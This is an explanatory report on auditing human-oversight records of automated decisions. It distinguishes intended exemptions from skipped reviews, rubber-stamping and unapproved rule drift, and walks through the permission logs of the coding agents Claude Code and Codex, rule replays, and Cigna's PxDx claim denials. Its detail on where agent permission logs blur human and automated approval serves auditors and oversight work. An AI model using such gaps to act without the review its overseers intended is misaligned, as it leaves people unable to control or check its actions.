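# Telling Intended Exemptions from Skipped Reviews in AI Oversight Records

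## Four reasons a record can show no real review

Many organisations now let software make decisions that their staff used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, grant a visa or change a line of code. Human oversight means that people monitor such a system and intervene when a decision looks wrong. Organisations that rely on it normally keep an oversight record with an entry for each decision. An auditor, regulator or court can later read the record to find out whether a person looked at the case.

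When an entry names no reviewer, the organisation's rules may not have required a review, or they may have required one that nobody did. Somebody may also have changed the rules without permission. Even when an entry names a reviewer, that person may have approved the case without reading it.

### Why some decisions go through without a person

A record usually shows no real review because there are too many decisions for people to check. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that having a person check every automated decision as it happens is often impractical in welfare distribution or healthcare triage.

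Exemptions can also protect the quality of the remaining reviews. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), warns that reviewers do worse work when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. It would let routine work proceed without human approval within limits declared beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume of decisions rises. It recommends reserving individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

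The review rule is the written or coded rule that sets out which decisions a person must review. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also calls for a statement of what the reviewer may do: correct a result, reject it, approve continued operation or stop the system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. A poor rule can therefore undermine oversight even when the reviewers are good.

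### What an oversight record holds

A typical entry identifies the case, the system's output, the rule the system applied, the reviewer (if any), when the reviewer received and decided the case, and the outcome. Some tools add a label showing how an action got permission.

Published lists of fields differ in ways that matter to an auditor. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks for six fields: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. The list omits the review rule, so an auditor with only those fields could see that nobody reviewed a case but couldn't tell whether anybody should have. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for networks of AI agents, suggests recording policy versions for high-risk operations, which would help to fill that gap. For each human decision, it also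 calls for recording the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications.

Protecting a log against tampering does not make up for missing fields. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a bare log of actions, times and permissions cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether somebody had the authority to intervene, and a usable amount of time, at the moment of decision, and the log contains neither fact. It also cannot establish whether a delegated authority was still valid when somebody used it. Janssen argues this from the structure of the questions, and has planned an experiment with expert panels but not yet reported results. He adds that a record with all the right fields can still be incomplete or false.

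### The four explanations

An exemption by design is a decision that an approved review rule allows to proceed without human review. The record of such a decision is expected to have no reviewer's name.

A skipped review is one that the rule required and nobody carried out. The reviewer may have been on leave, or the queue may have been too long. *AOS* treats having no one available as a failure that the organisation's policy must cover, for example by naming another approver or halting the task. A system that carries on when nobody answers can leave the same entry as an exempt case.

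Rubber-stamping is recording an approval without really examining the case, so the entry looks like one for a proper review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in running AI systems, notes that a person can be formally part of every decision and still provide no meaningful oversight. *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports findings on recruitment by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a case study of a hiring manager whose software scores candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as rubber-stamped, although the same manager gave other candidates a proper review in the same process.

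Policy drift is a change in what gets reviewed that no authorised person decided or recorded. Someone edits a threshold in a settings file, or an update resets a default. From then on the system applies the new rule consistently, so each decision that escapes review looks like an intended exemption. Organisations can guard against this by documenting changes. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) now calls for a documented process for assessing the risks of significant changes.

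### Bad design and failed operation

Financial auditors have long distinguished a badly designed control from a sound one that people fail to carry out. A control is any procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as human review. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, defines both problems.

- A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would miss its objective even if it operated exactly as designed.
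- A deficiency in operation exists when the design is sound but the control does not work that way in practice, or when whoever carries it out lacks the authority or competence to do it well.

Suppose a lender's review rule exempts all loans under £50,000, and most of the bad loans are for £40,000. The rule's design is at fault, because reviewers would miss most of the bad loans even if they checked every loan it required them to. If the rule does require review of the bad loans but reviewers never open them, the fault is in its operation.

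A skipped review is normally a failure of operation. Rubber-stamping is a failure of operation when the reviewer has enough time but doesn't read the file, and a failure of design when the reviewer is assigned several hundred files a day. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poor design can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

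Policy drift fits neither definition well, because the approved rule may be sound and the system may be carrying out its current rule without error. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* has a third category, implementation, which concerns whether the control exists and the organisation has put it into operation. Drift probably fits best there, because the organisation approved one rule and is running another.

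The reason a record shows no real review affects the remedy. Reviewers who don't read may need training, but training won't fix a wrong threshold in the software. The reason also affects how serious a lapse looks, since *AS 2201* says an individual control can be effective even if it doesn't work perfectly every time.

### A worked example

An invented grants office uses software to decide 1,000 hardship claims in a month. Its approved review rule requires an official to review every claim above £500 before payment. Before that month, a contractor raised the threshold in the software to £600, and no manager agreed to the change. The month's decisions break down as follows.

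| What happened | Decisions | Entry in the log | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of £500 or less, exempt under the approved rule | 670 | No review | No |
| Claim above £500 and up to £600, exempt only under the threshold nobody approved | 30 | No review | Yes: policy drift |
| Claim above £600, review due, nobody carried it out | 60 | No review | Yes: skipped review |
| Claim above £600, official examined and approved it | 200 | Approval | No |
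| Claim above £600, official approved it unread | 40 | Approval | Yes: rubber-stamping |

The log has 760 entries with no review and 240 with an approval, so the office reports that it reviewed 24% of its decisions. The true number of failures is 30 + 60 + 40 = 130, but no one can work that out from the 24%.

An office with anywhere from zero to 1,000 failures could report the same headline figure. It would have none if the approved rule exempted all 760 unreviewed claims and officials read all of the other 240. It would have 1,000 if all 760 needed a review and officials approved the other 240 without reading them.

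The reported review rate depends partly on how many claims are counted as due for review. The approved rule called for a review of 330 claims (30 + 60 + 240), and 200 of them (61%) got a real one. A manager working from the £600 threshold in the software would count 300 reviews due and 240 approvals, and report 80% in good faith.

A rising figure is no more reliable. If officials had approved the 60 skipped claims without reading them, the reported share would have risen to 30%, but there would still have been 130 failures.

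The 130 are departures from the approved rule, not necessarily wrong payments. Some of the 670 exempt claims may also have been paid wrongly. If many were, £500 was a poor threshold, and this count misses that design failure.

### The questions an auditor has to answer

An auditor who wants to find the 130 has four questions to work through, in this order.

1. Was a review due? The auditor applies the rule that the software was running to each entry. For the grants office, 700 claims come out as exempt and 300 as needing review.
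2. Did the review happen? Of the 300, 240 show an approval. The other 60 are skipped reviews.
3. Was the review real? This separates the 200 approvals that an official considered from the 40 that nobody read. The office's log cannot do it.
4. Was the rule itself authorised? The auditor compares the rule in the software with the last version that an authorised person approved. The two differ, and 30 of the 700 "exempt" claims turn out to have needed a review.

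The fourth question needs evidence from outside the decision log, such as change histories and signed approvals, and its answer can overturn answers to the first. A rule replay helps with the fourth question. The auditor runs the approved review rule over the logged decisions and compares the result with what the organisation did. For the grants office, the replay would show that 330 reviews were due. A replay works only if the log holds the facts the rule depends on, in this case the amount of each claim.

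*AS 2201* ranks kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself, so a manager's assurance that "officials check everything over £500" would settle none of the four questions. A rule replay is stronger evidence because it is a form of performing the control again. Under the standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

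The third question is the hardest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, what the screen showed them about the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also proposes inserting materially wrong proposals, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether reviewers notice. The paper concludes that where approvals are a formality, the system has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy gives it.

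### What makes a review effective

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give reviewers a way to intervene and override it. Reviewers must have the relevant information and be free in practice to use the override. They must also be trying to reduce the risk to the people affected, as their role requires.

A record may show that reviewers had the authority to override a system without showing that they lacked the time, training or management support to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override the result. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An entry showing that an adviser accepted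 the algorithm's category would not show any of these constraints.

The EDPS therefore wants regular external audits that cover the reviewers as well as the technology. It wants auditors to examine how far reviewers depend on the system's output, whether they form a view before seeing it, and whether they have enough time and information. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this calls for further questions, since such close agreement may also reflect trust in the tool. It is cautious about reviewing only a sample of decisions, because the check comes after the decisions have taken effect and people outside the sample may be affected by errors that nobody notices.

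The UK guidance is more of a working checklist. ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, tells organisations to assess regularly where human review is most useful, to give reviewers a manageable caseload and proper training, and to make sure that they are independent and can influence senior decisions. Organisations should log reviewers' decisions, including what they considered, and keep the reasons for every override. As an option the toolkit suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. (The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

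The grants office could not have learned about its 40 unread claims from a log of overrides alone, because an official who approves everything never adds an entry to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers also document their reasons when they agree with the system, and that auditors check a sample of those agreements. Reviewers can still paste in the same sentence every time, but an auditor can find the repetition.

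## What coding agents log when no one is asked for approval

The grants office's log had the same "No review" entry for exempt claims, skipped reviews and claims that went unreviewed because the threshold had changed. Coding agents are AI programs that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They carry out many small actions without asking anyone, so they produce similar entries in large numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code is a good test case because the company publishes a definition of each field in the agent's log.

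### How Claude Code decides whether to ask

When the AI model calls a tool, for example to edit a file or run a command, Claude Code allows the call, refuses it or asks the user for approval. Anthropic documents six steps for this decision, which Claude Code follows in order until one determines the outcome.

1. **Hooks.** Claude Code runs any checking scripts that the organisation or developer has attached. A script can refuse the action, but a script's permission doesn't override the deny and ask rules that come next.
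2. **Deny rules.** If one matches, Claude Code refuses the action.
3. **Ask rules.** If one matches, Claude Code asks for confirmation.
4. **Permission mode.** This is a general setting for the session, and some modes approve whole classes of action.
5. **Allow rules.** If one matches, Claude Code approves the action. At this step it also approves some actions that need no rule, such as reading a file in the project folder.
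6. **The user.** Claude Code asks about anything left over. In an application that another company has built on Claude Code, the question goes to that company's own code, which may or may not put it to a person.

How often Claude Code asks the user for approval depends most on its permission mode. According to Anthropic, Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode accepts file edits in the project folder without asking, and another refuses any action that would have needed approval. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, but it doesn't review routine reads and edits.

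A user's answer to one approval prompt can also cover later actions. According to Anthropic, when a user answers a prompt about a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same code repository. A similar answer about a file edit lasts only until the session ends. A command may therefore run without a prompt because a developer chose that answer months earlier.

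### The record of a permission decision

If an organisation has turned on log export, Claude Code sends a "tool_decision" event each time it decides whether to allow a tool call. The event holds the time, the tool's name, an ID that links the decision to the tool's result, and details identifying the session and user. A "decision" field holds "accept" or "reject". A "source" field records where the decision came from and has six possible values.

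| Value of "source" | Meaning in an interactive terminal session |
|---|---|
| config | Claude Code decided without an answer from the user |
| hook | An attached script decided |
| user_permanent | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" |
| user_temporary | The user approved the action once, or approved file access for the rest of the session |
| user_abort | The user dismissed the question without answering |
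| user_reject | The user chose "No" |

The four "user" values reliably show that a person dealt with the action only in interactive terminal sessions. There, Claude Code uses each label only for the choice itself and logs "config" for later actions under the same permission. In non-interactive sessions, and in applications built with Anthropic's Agent SDK (its toolkit for developers), later actions also get the original "user" label.

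Suppose a developer chooses "don't ask again" once and the agent then runs 50 matching commands. A terminal session logs one user approval and 50 "config" entries, while an SDK application logs 51 user approvals. An auditor who counted labels would conclude that the SDK user had reviewed every command, although the developer answered only one prompt in each case.

### What "config" can mean

Anthropic lists the automatic decisions that Claude Code logs as "config":

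- a match with the project's settings;
- a match with an allow or deny rule in the user's personal settings;
- a policy that the organisation's administrators manage centrally;
- a list of allowed or disallowed tools supplied when the session started;
- the permission mode;
- a verdict from the auto mode classifier;
- a permission that the user gave earlier in the same interactive session;
- Claude Code's built-in treatment of the tool as safe.

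The value doesn't show which of these applied, and the difference matters for oversight. A centrally managed policy is probably an intended exemption, since administrators chose it. A rule in one developer's personal settings may be one that nobody in charge has seen. When Claude Code treats a tool as safe, that judgement is Anthropic's, and the organisation may not have adopted it.

"Config" also covers failed permission requests, where a review was due but nobody carried it out. A request can fail when the code that should answer it returns an invalid result, or when the input connection closes while the request is pending.

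If the "decision" field is "accept", something approved the action and it went ahead. If it is "reject", the cause may be a deny rule, the permission mode or a classifier block. Failed requests are probably logged as "reject" too, because Claude Code used to log them as rejections by the user. An auditor looking for harm should therefore start with the accepted "config" entries. The rejected ones record actions that did not go ahead, although a large number of them might mean that people weren't receiving questions they were supposed to answer.

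That older label can mislead anyone comparing logs over time. Before version 2.1.216, Anthropic says, Claude Code reported failed permission requests as "user_reject", so older logs can show a rejection by a user who never saw the request. After an upgrade, recorded user rejections could fall and "config" refusals could rise even if no one's behavior changed. Version 2.1.216 also changed the label for some interrupted requests from "user_reject" to "user_abort". The exported data includes the software version, so an auditor can split the log at the upgrade.

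### What the mode, waiting time and classifier fields add

Since version 2.1.301, each "tool_decision" event has included the permission mode in force when the check began. A separate event records each change of mode, including the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut. For earlier versions, an auditor has to infer the mode from these change events, which isn't possible if the session never left its starting mode. The inference can also be wrong if the agent handed work to a subagent (a helper agent with its own task), because a subagent can run in a different mode.

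Knowing the mode rules out some explanations for an accepted "config" entry. In Manual mode, the entry can't come from the mode automatically approving edits, but it could still come from an allow rule, an earlier permission or a tool that Claude Code treats as safe. The change event identifies the session in which somebody switched modes. The organisation's own policy determines whether the switch was allowed.

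The waiting-time record comes from tracing, an optional feature that times each stage of the agent's work. Anthropic's *Monitoring* defines the record "claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user", which holds the permission decision, its source and the time spent waiting for it. If a refusal labelled "config" followed a two-minute wait, a failed request would become more likely, because a deny rule needs no such wait. A slow checking script could cause the same delay, so the auditor would still want an error log. Tracing is off by default, so many organisations will have no waiting times.

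The "classifier_verdict" field directly addresses one meaning of "config". It has four values, which Anthropic also uses for Cowork, its agent for office tasks.

- **allow:** the classifier approved the action.
- **block:** the classifier blocked it. A check that breaks down partway can also end up here.
- **no_verdict:** the check ran but gave no usable answer, so the software refused the action.
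- **unavailable:** the check could not run or finish, so the software refused the action.

An accepted entry with the verdict "allow" was checked automatically but not by a person, though the log still gives its source as "config". The entry records a missing review if the company's review rule requires a person, however good the classifier is, and an exemption by design if the rule accepts an automated check for that kind of action.

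A missing verdict is harder to interpret. The "classifier_verdict" field is absent when a permission rule decided the case or when auto mode approved an action without consulting the classifier. Versions before 2.1.301 never sent it. It can also be missing when an organisation caps the number of fields per event, because it and "permission_mode" are among the first fields the export software drops.

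### How OpenAI's Codex labels the same decisions

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs by default inside a sandbox that limits the files and network connections it can reach. An approval policy controls when it must stop and ask for approval, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains.

Codex's log distinguishes human answers from automated reviews. In a change dated 19 March 2026 to OpenAI's *codex-otel* (2026), the component that exports Codex's logs, a developer gave approvals from the automated reviewer their own source label, "automated_reviewer". Direct approvals by a user are still labelled "user", and approvals that follow from settings are still labelled "config". An auditor can therefore tell an automated review from a settings-based approval by the source label alone. Claude Code labels both "config", so an auditor needs the "classifier_verdict" field to tell them apart, and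 only recent versions send that field.

Codex's "config" label still doesn't identify the setting that applied, but Codex's log of network connections is more informative. mcgrew-oai (2026), a contributor to Codex, described a network event that records the scope of the policy, the decision, its source and a reason. An entry can combine the decision "allow" with the reason "not_allowed", which means that the basic policy didn't permit the site but an override let the connection go ahead. If the entry recorded only the decision, it would look like any other permitted connection.

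OpenAI uses these logs to investigate alerts. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, an AI agent examines the original request, the approval decisions and the network decisions around a suspicious event. It then passes its analysis to the security team, which has to separate expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real problems. To tell these apart, the team needs to know why an action went ahead as well as whether it did.

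### Fields that would settle the matter

Four more fields would remove most of the doubt about a "config" entry.

- **Rule identifier:** the rule that decided the case. It separates a company-wide policy from a developer's saved permission.
- **Rule version:** the exact text in force at the time. Without it, an auditor may test a March decision against a rule that somebody rewrote in June.
- **Clause matched:** the condition within the rule that applied. A rule may exempt both test runs and small edits, and the auditor needs to know which exemption the software used.
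- **Reason:** why nobody was asked. "Exempt", "no approver available" and "request failed" are different findings.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) shows how this can work. It is an open-source program that applies an organisation's written rules on behalf of other software. The other program sends OPA the facts of a case, OPA evaluates the rules and returns an answer, and its decision log keeps the facts, the answer and the revision of the policy. An invented entry for a coding agent, shortened, might look like this:

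```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-1042",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:14:07Z",
  "bundles": {"agent_rules": {"revision": "v7"}},
  "path": "agent/approval",
  "input": {"action": "edit", "folder": "src"},
  "result": {"ask": false, "clause": 2, "reason": "exempt edit"}
}
```

The "revision" is a label the organisation attaches when it publishes a set of rules. If the label matches an entry in the organisation's change history, the auditor can retrieve the rules as they stood on 3 November and see who approved them. OPA doesn't add the clause and the reason by itself, so whoever writes the policy has to include them in the answer, as in this example. ai-tool-guard, a small open-source library for AI tools, has them built in. According to its *Decision Records*, the library produces a record with the rules that matched and a readable reason whether it allows an action, refuses it or calls for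 approval.

Claude Code versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could send a "safety_event" for certain checks, with a reason code and the settings source of the rule involved. An auditor could tell a company-managed rule from one in a user's own settings, although the event didn't record the rule's version. Claude Code stopped sending the event in version 2.1.312. Anthropic now refers users to "tool_decision" events, and acknowledges that these don't always show which check refused an action.

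As a partial substitute for a policy version, Claude Code can export a digest of the centrally managed settings, which is a short code computed from their full text. Machines with the same digest are running the same managed policy. Claude Code sends a new event when those settings change, so an organisation that opts in can compare the digest with that of its approved settings and find machines that differ. The digest doesn't cover a developer's personal rules or the permissions given during a session.

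A complete record would also identify the software version, because the software determines how the rules combine. In November 2025, Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* listed allow rules before ask rules. The current order puts ask rules first. An action that matches one rule of each kind would have gone ahead under the older order but now prompts a question. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers different agent software, also puts allow rules before ask rules. The same settings file can produce different reviews in different products, or in different versions of the same product.

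Suppliers can change the defaults as well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user had pinned another default. A team that had relied on the old default would have had fewer human reviews from that date without anyone on the team deciding this. The team's own records might not mention the change, so the supplier's release notes are also evidence for an auditor looking for policy drift.

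### Replaying the rule on eight actions

When the log contains no reason, an auditor can use a rule replay to work out what the reason should have been. Suppose a software company has approved version 7 of its review rule. The rule has three clauses, and the first one that fits an action applies.

1. A person must approve any change to the deployment folder, which controls what customers receive.
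2. The agent may read project files, run the tests and edit other project files without approval.
3. A person must approve everything else.

The table shows an invented session of eight actions. The last two columns are the auditor's work.

| No. | Action | Logged decision and source | Approved rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the project notes | accept, config | Exempt (clause 2) | Agrees |
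| 2 | Run the tests | accept, config | Exempt (clause 2) | Agrees |
| 3 | Edit the login page | accept, config | Exempt (clause 2) | Agrees |
| 4 | Install a software package | accept, user_permanent | Review due (clause 3) | Agrees |
| 5 | Install another package | accept, config | Review due (clause 3) | Review missing |
| 6 | Edit a deployment file | accept, config | Review due (clause 1) | Review missing |
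| 7 | Delete a branch on the shared server | reject, config | Review due (clause 3) | Review missing, action refused |
| 8 | Run the tests with a new option | accept, user_temporary | Exempt (clause 2) | Unnecessary review |

The auditor first obtains the approved text of version 7 and confirms who signed it and when it took effect. A copy from the developer's computer isn't sufficient, because it may have changed.

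Next, the auditor checks that the log records the facts each clause depends on, which here are the type of action and the folder. Claude Code leaves out command text unless the organisation turns on detailed logging, and without that text the auditor couldn't tell a test run from a package installation.

The auditor then applies the three clauses to each action without looking at how the agent handled it. The fourth column shows the results, with four actions exempt and four needing a review. The auditor then compares these results with the log and finds that only one of the four required reviews took place. Of the six "config" entries, three were proper exemptions and three were missing reviews.

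To help explain the missing reviews, the auditor does a second replay using the rules that the software was running during the session. If those rules also required a review, the software or the people failed to carry it out. If they didn't, the running rules differed from the approved ones.

For action 5, the running rules included an exemption that the developer had saved at action 4 by choosing "don't ask again". Version 7 doesn't let developers create exemptions, so this is policy drift on a small scale. For action 6, the second replay shows no ask rule for the deployment folder. The change history shows that a developer deleted the rule while tidying the settings file, without a manager's approval, so this is also policy drift. For action 7, the running rules required the agent to ask, but an error log shows that the request failed. This is a skipped review, but it did less damage because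 the agent didn't delete the branch.

Action 4 agrees with the rule because a person answered. Approval rates and planted cases can help show whether the developer read the question before answering, but a replay can't.

### The formal version from process mining

Process mining is a field of computer science that studies how organisations work by analysing their event logs. One of its methods, conformance checking, compares a log with a model of the permitted process. A rule replay is a simple case of conformance checking.

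The model for the software company starts with a request from the agent, then splits into two branches. If the approved rule calls for a review, the process must go through one. If the action is exempt, the process goes through a silent step, which moves it forward but leaves nothing in the log. Both branches end with the agent either running the action or refusing it.

To check an action, the auditor matches its log entries to a path through the model. This matching is called an alignment. The auditor looks for the alignment with the fewest mismatches, which are visible steps that appear only in the log or only in the path. Silent steps don't count as mismatches, because nobody expects to find them in the log.

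| Action | Entries in the log | Path in the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request, run | request, silent step, run | 0 |
| 4 | request, review, run | request, review, run | 0 |
| 6 | request, run | request, review, run | 1 |
| 7 | request, refuse | request, review, refuse | 1 |
| 8 | request, review, run | request, silent step, run | 1 |

Actions 1 and 6 have identical log entries. They get different costs only because the model's branches depend on the facts of each action. If the model made review optional without a condition, action 6 could also take the silent step, and the check would find no deviation anywhere. Many process diagrams have an optional review box like this, and an auditor has to add the condition before using the diagram to find skipped reviews.

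Analysts often reduce the result to a single fitness score, where 1 means perfect agreement:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of matching nothing)

In the example, actions 5, 6, 7 and 8 each have one mismatch, for a total of 4. The log has 18 entries and the required paths have 20 visible steps, so if nothing matched there would be 38 mismatches. The fitness is therefore 1 − 4/38, or about 0.89. The score is high even though three of the four required reviews never happened, because it counts every request and every completed action as a success. It also gives the unnecessary review of a test run the same weight as the missing review of a deployment file. An organisation can give missing reviews more weight, but it should report the number of reviews due and the number carried out alongside any score.

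### What a replay can miss

A replay covers only the actions in the log. Claude Code doesn't export events unless configured to, and a developer's own setting can disable the export if administrators haven't locked it. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own configuration file, so a downloaded project can't use them to redirect the logs. An auditor can test for gaps by matching IDs. In Claude Code, the record of a completed action has the same ID as the permission decision behind it, so a completed action with no matching decision suggests part of the log is missing.

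The facts in the log can also be wrong. If a clerk at the grants office had entered a £4,500 claim as £450, the replay would have shown the claim as exempt. In Claude Code, a permission check can alter a command before it runs, so the command in the decision event may differ from the one in the result. The auditor should compare the two before relying on either. OPA can remove sensitive facts from its log to protect privacy, but this may remove a fact that a clause depends on.

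Some decisions can't be reproduced by applying a fixed rule. The auto mode classifier considers what the user has said in the conversation, and an organisation can change which AI model does the checking. An auditor can confirm that a check took place and what the verdict was, but reproducing the verdict would require running the same model on the same conversation, and the result might still differ.

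The most serious mistake is to replay a rule that nobody approved. If the company's auditor had used only the rules on the developer's machine, actions 5 and 6 would have matched them. A version number or digest wouldn't have helped by itself, because an unapproved rule has those too. Where the rule came from matters even more when an organisation uses regular replays to detect drift, as a bank might with its transaction monitoring.

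## Review times in Cigna's claim denials

A rule replay can't show whether the person who approved something read it first. One clue is the review time, the time between a reviewer seeing a case and deciding it. The best-known dispute about review times concerns Cigna, a US health insurer that covers or administers plans for about 18 million people. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. It described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", in which doctors signed denials in bulk.

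### How PxDx handles a claim

PxDx checks bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. Cigna and its critics agree on the outline.

1. **The bill arrives.** The patient's doctor sends Cigna a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. **The software compares the codes.** Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure medically necessary. For vitamin D tests, the list has more than 200 diagnosis codes.
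3. **Matching claims go through.** If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically.
4. **Mismatched claims go into a batch.** The software sends them to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. **The medical director signs.** An electronic signature turns the mismatches into denials, and Cigna writes to the patient and the doctor.

The patient can then appeal, or the doctor can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code.

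The size of the batches is in dispute. Patients suing Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. Cigna says a physician gets no more than 50 at a time and reviews them individually, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. A former Cigna doctor also gave the number 50, but told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

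Cost explains much of PxDx's design. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop it, told ProPublica that paying many small bills had been cheaper than reviewing them. Normally, a nurse screened the claim and a medical director reviewed it, and processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Under PxDx, the doctors no longer had to open the file.

Cigna also chose deliberately which procedures to include in PxDx. In 2014 it was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. Officials estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They expected "a negative customer experience" and added it anyway. A former official said Cigna's lawyers had approved the original idea for the system. People with authority made these decisions and recorded at least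 some of them, so this was not policy drift, whatever the system's faults.

### The numbers and the arithmetic

ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One of them denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, each over two months. If all these figures cover the same period, these three doctors signed most of the 300,000 denials.

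At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials over two months take 100 hours of work across the whole company, and a batch of 50 takes one minute. The former doctor described spending 10 seconds on 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each, which is six times faster, but neither pace leaves time to read a file.

ProPublica doesn't explain how the 1.2-second average was measured. A company could produce such a figure by dividing the time between opening and submitting each batch by the number of claims in it. That method would miss any reading the doctor did beforehand and include time the doctor spent on other things while the batch was open. It would also hide differences between claims. If doctors spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the other 99, the average would still be 1.2 seconds.

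A workload limit avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on a timer. It is the most time a reviewer could have given each case on average:

maximum average time = hours available ÷ number of cases

For the medical director with about 60,000 denials a month, the result depends on how many hours went into PxDx.

| Hours spent on PxDx in the month | Maximum average time per claim |
|---|---|
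| 20 | 1.2 seconds |
| 160 (a full-time job with no other duties) | 9.6 seconds |
| 250 | 15 seconds |
| 744 (every hour of a 31-day month) | 45 seconds |

The 9.6-second limit depends only on the doctor's hours and the number of denials, so idle windows, early reading and slow computers can't change it. The hours are already generous, since the doctor presumably had meetings and other work. The count is more open to challenge. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the spreadsheet column gave total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. If the true count were half as large, the limit would be 19.2 seconds. If colleagues had signed some of the denials under this doctor's name, the count would be a poor measure of how fast the doctor worked, but Cigna's records would then name the wrong reviewer for those denials.

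The limit applies to the average, so the doctor could still have reviewed some claims carefully. For example, spending five minutes on each of 600 claims would have taken 50 hours and left less than seven seconds for each of the other 59,400.

A workload limit can also be used to estimate how many doctors proper reviews would need. At five minutes a claim, 60,000 claims a month would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time doctors. Muney told ProPublica that manually reviewing each rejection would mean hiring many more medical directors and would not be efficient.

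### What Cigna had promised

Whether 9.6 seconds is too short depends on what the doctor was supposed to do. A doctor can't read a patient's history in that time but might be able to compare two codes.

Cigna describes PxDx as a sorting tool. In a statement dated 27 July 2023, Cigna (2023) said that the system uses software to match codes and that this is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and that Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims the system checks. According to Cigna, PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and most patients face no extra cost because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for the unpaid amount. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject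 claims*, the company called the process "an industry-standard review" and compared it with the US government's Medicare review. ProPublica disputes the comparison, reporting that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject them on medical grounds.

An auditor needs to know what the doctor added to the decision, whether or not PxDx counts as AI, because a list of codes can determine the outcome of a claim as completely as a neural network can.

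If the 94% figure held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6% of about five million claims, and Cigna paid the other 4.7 million or so with no doctor involved. Those payments were probably exempt from review by design. Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code restricts who may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity, but it doesn't restrict who may approve one. Only the denials therefore require a reviewer, so criticising Cigna for a review rate of 6% would be misleading.

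The patients base the duty to review denials on Cigna's policies and the California law. They allege that the policies promise that determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director", and the law requires a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to make them. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) replied that the patients had found nothing in their benefit plans that would prevent it from using a process like PxDx.

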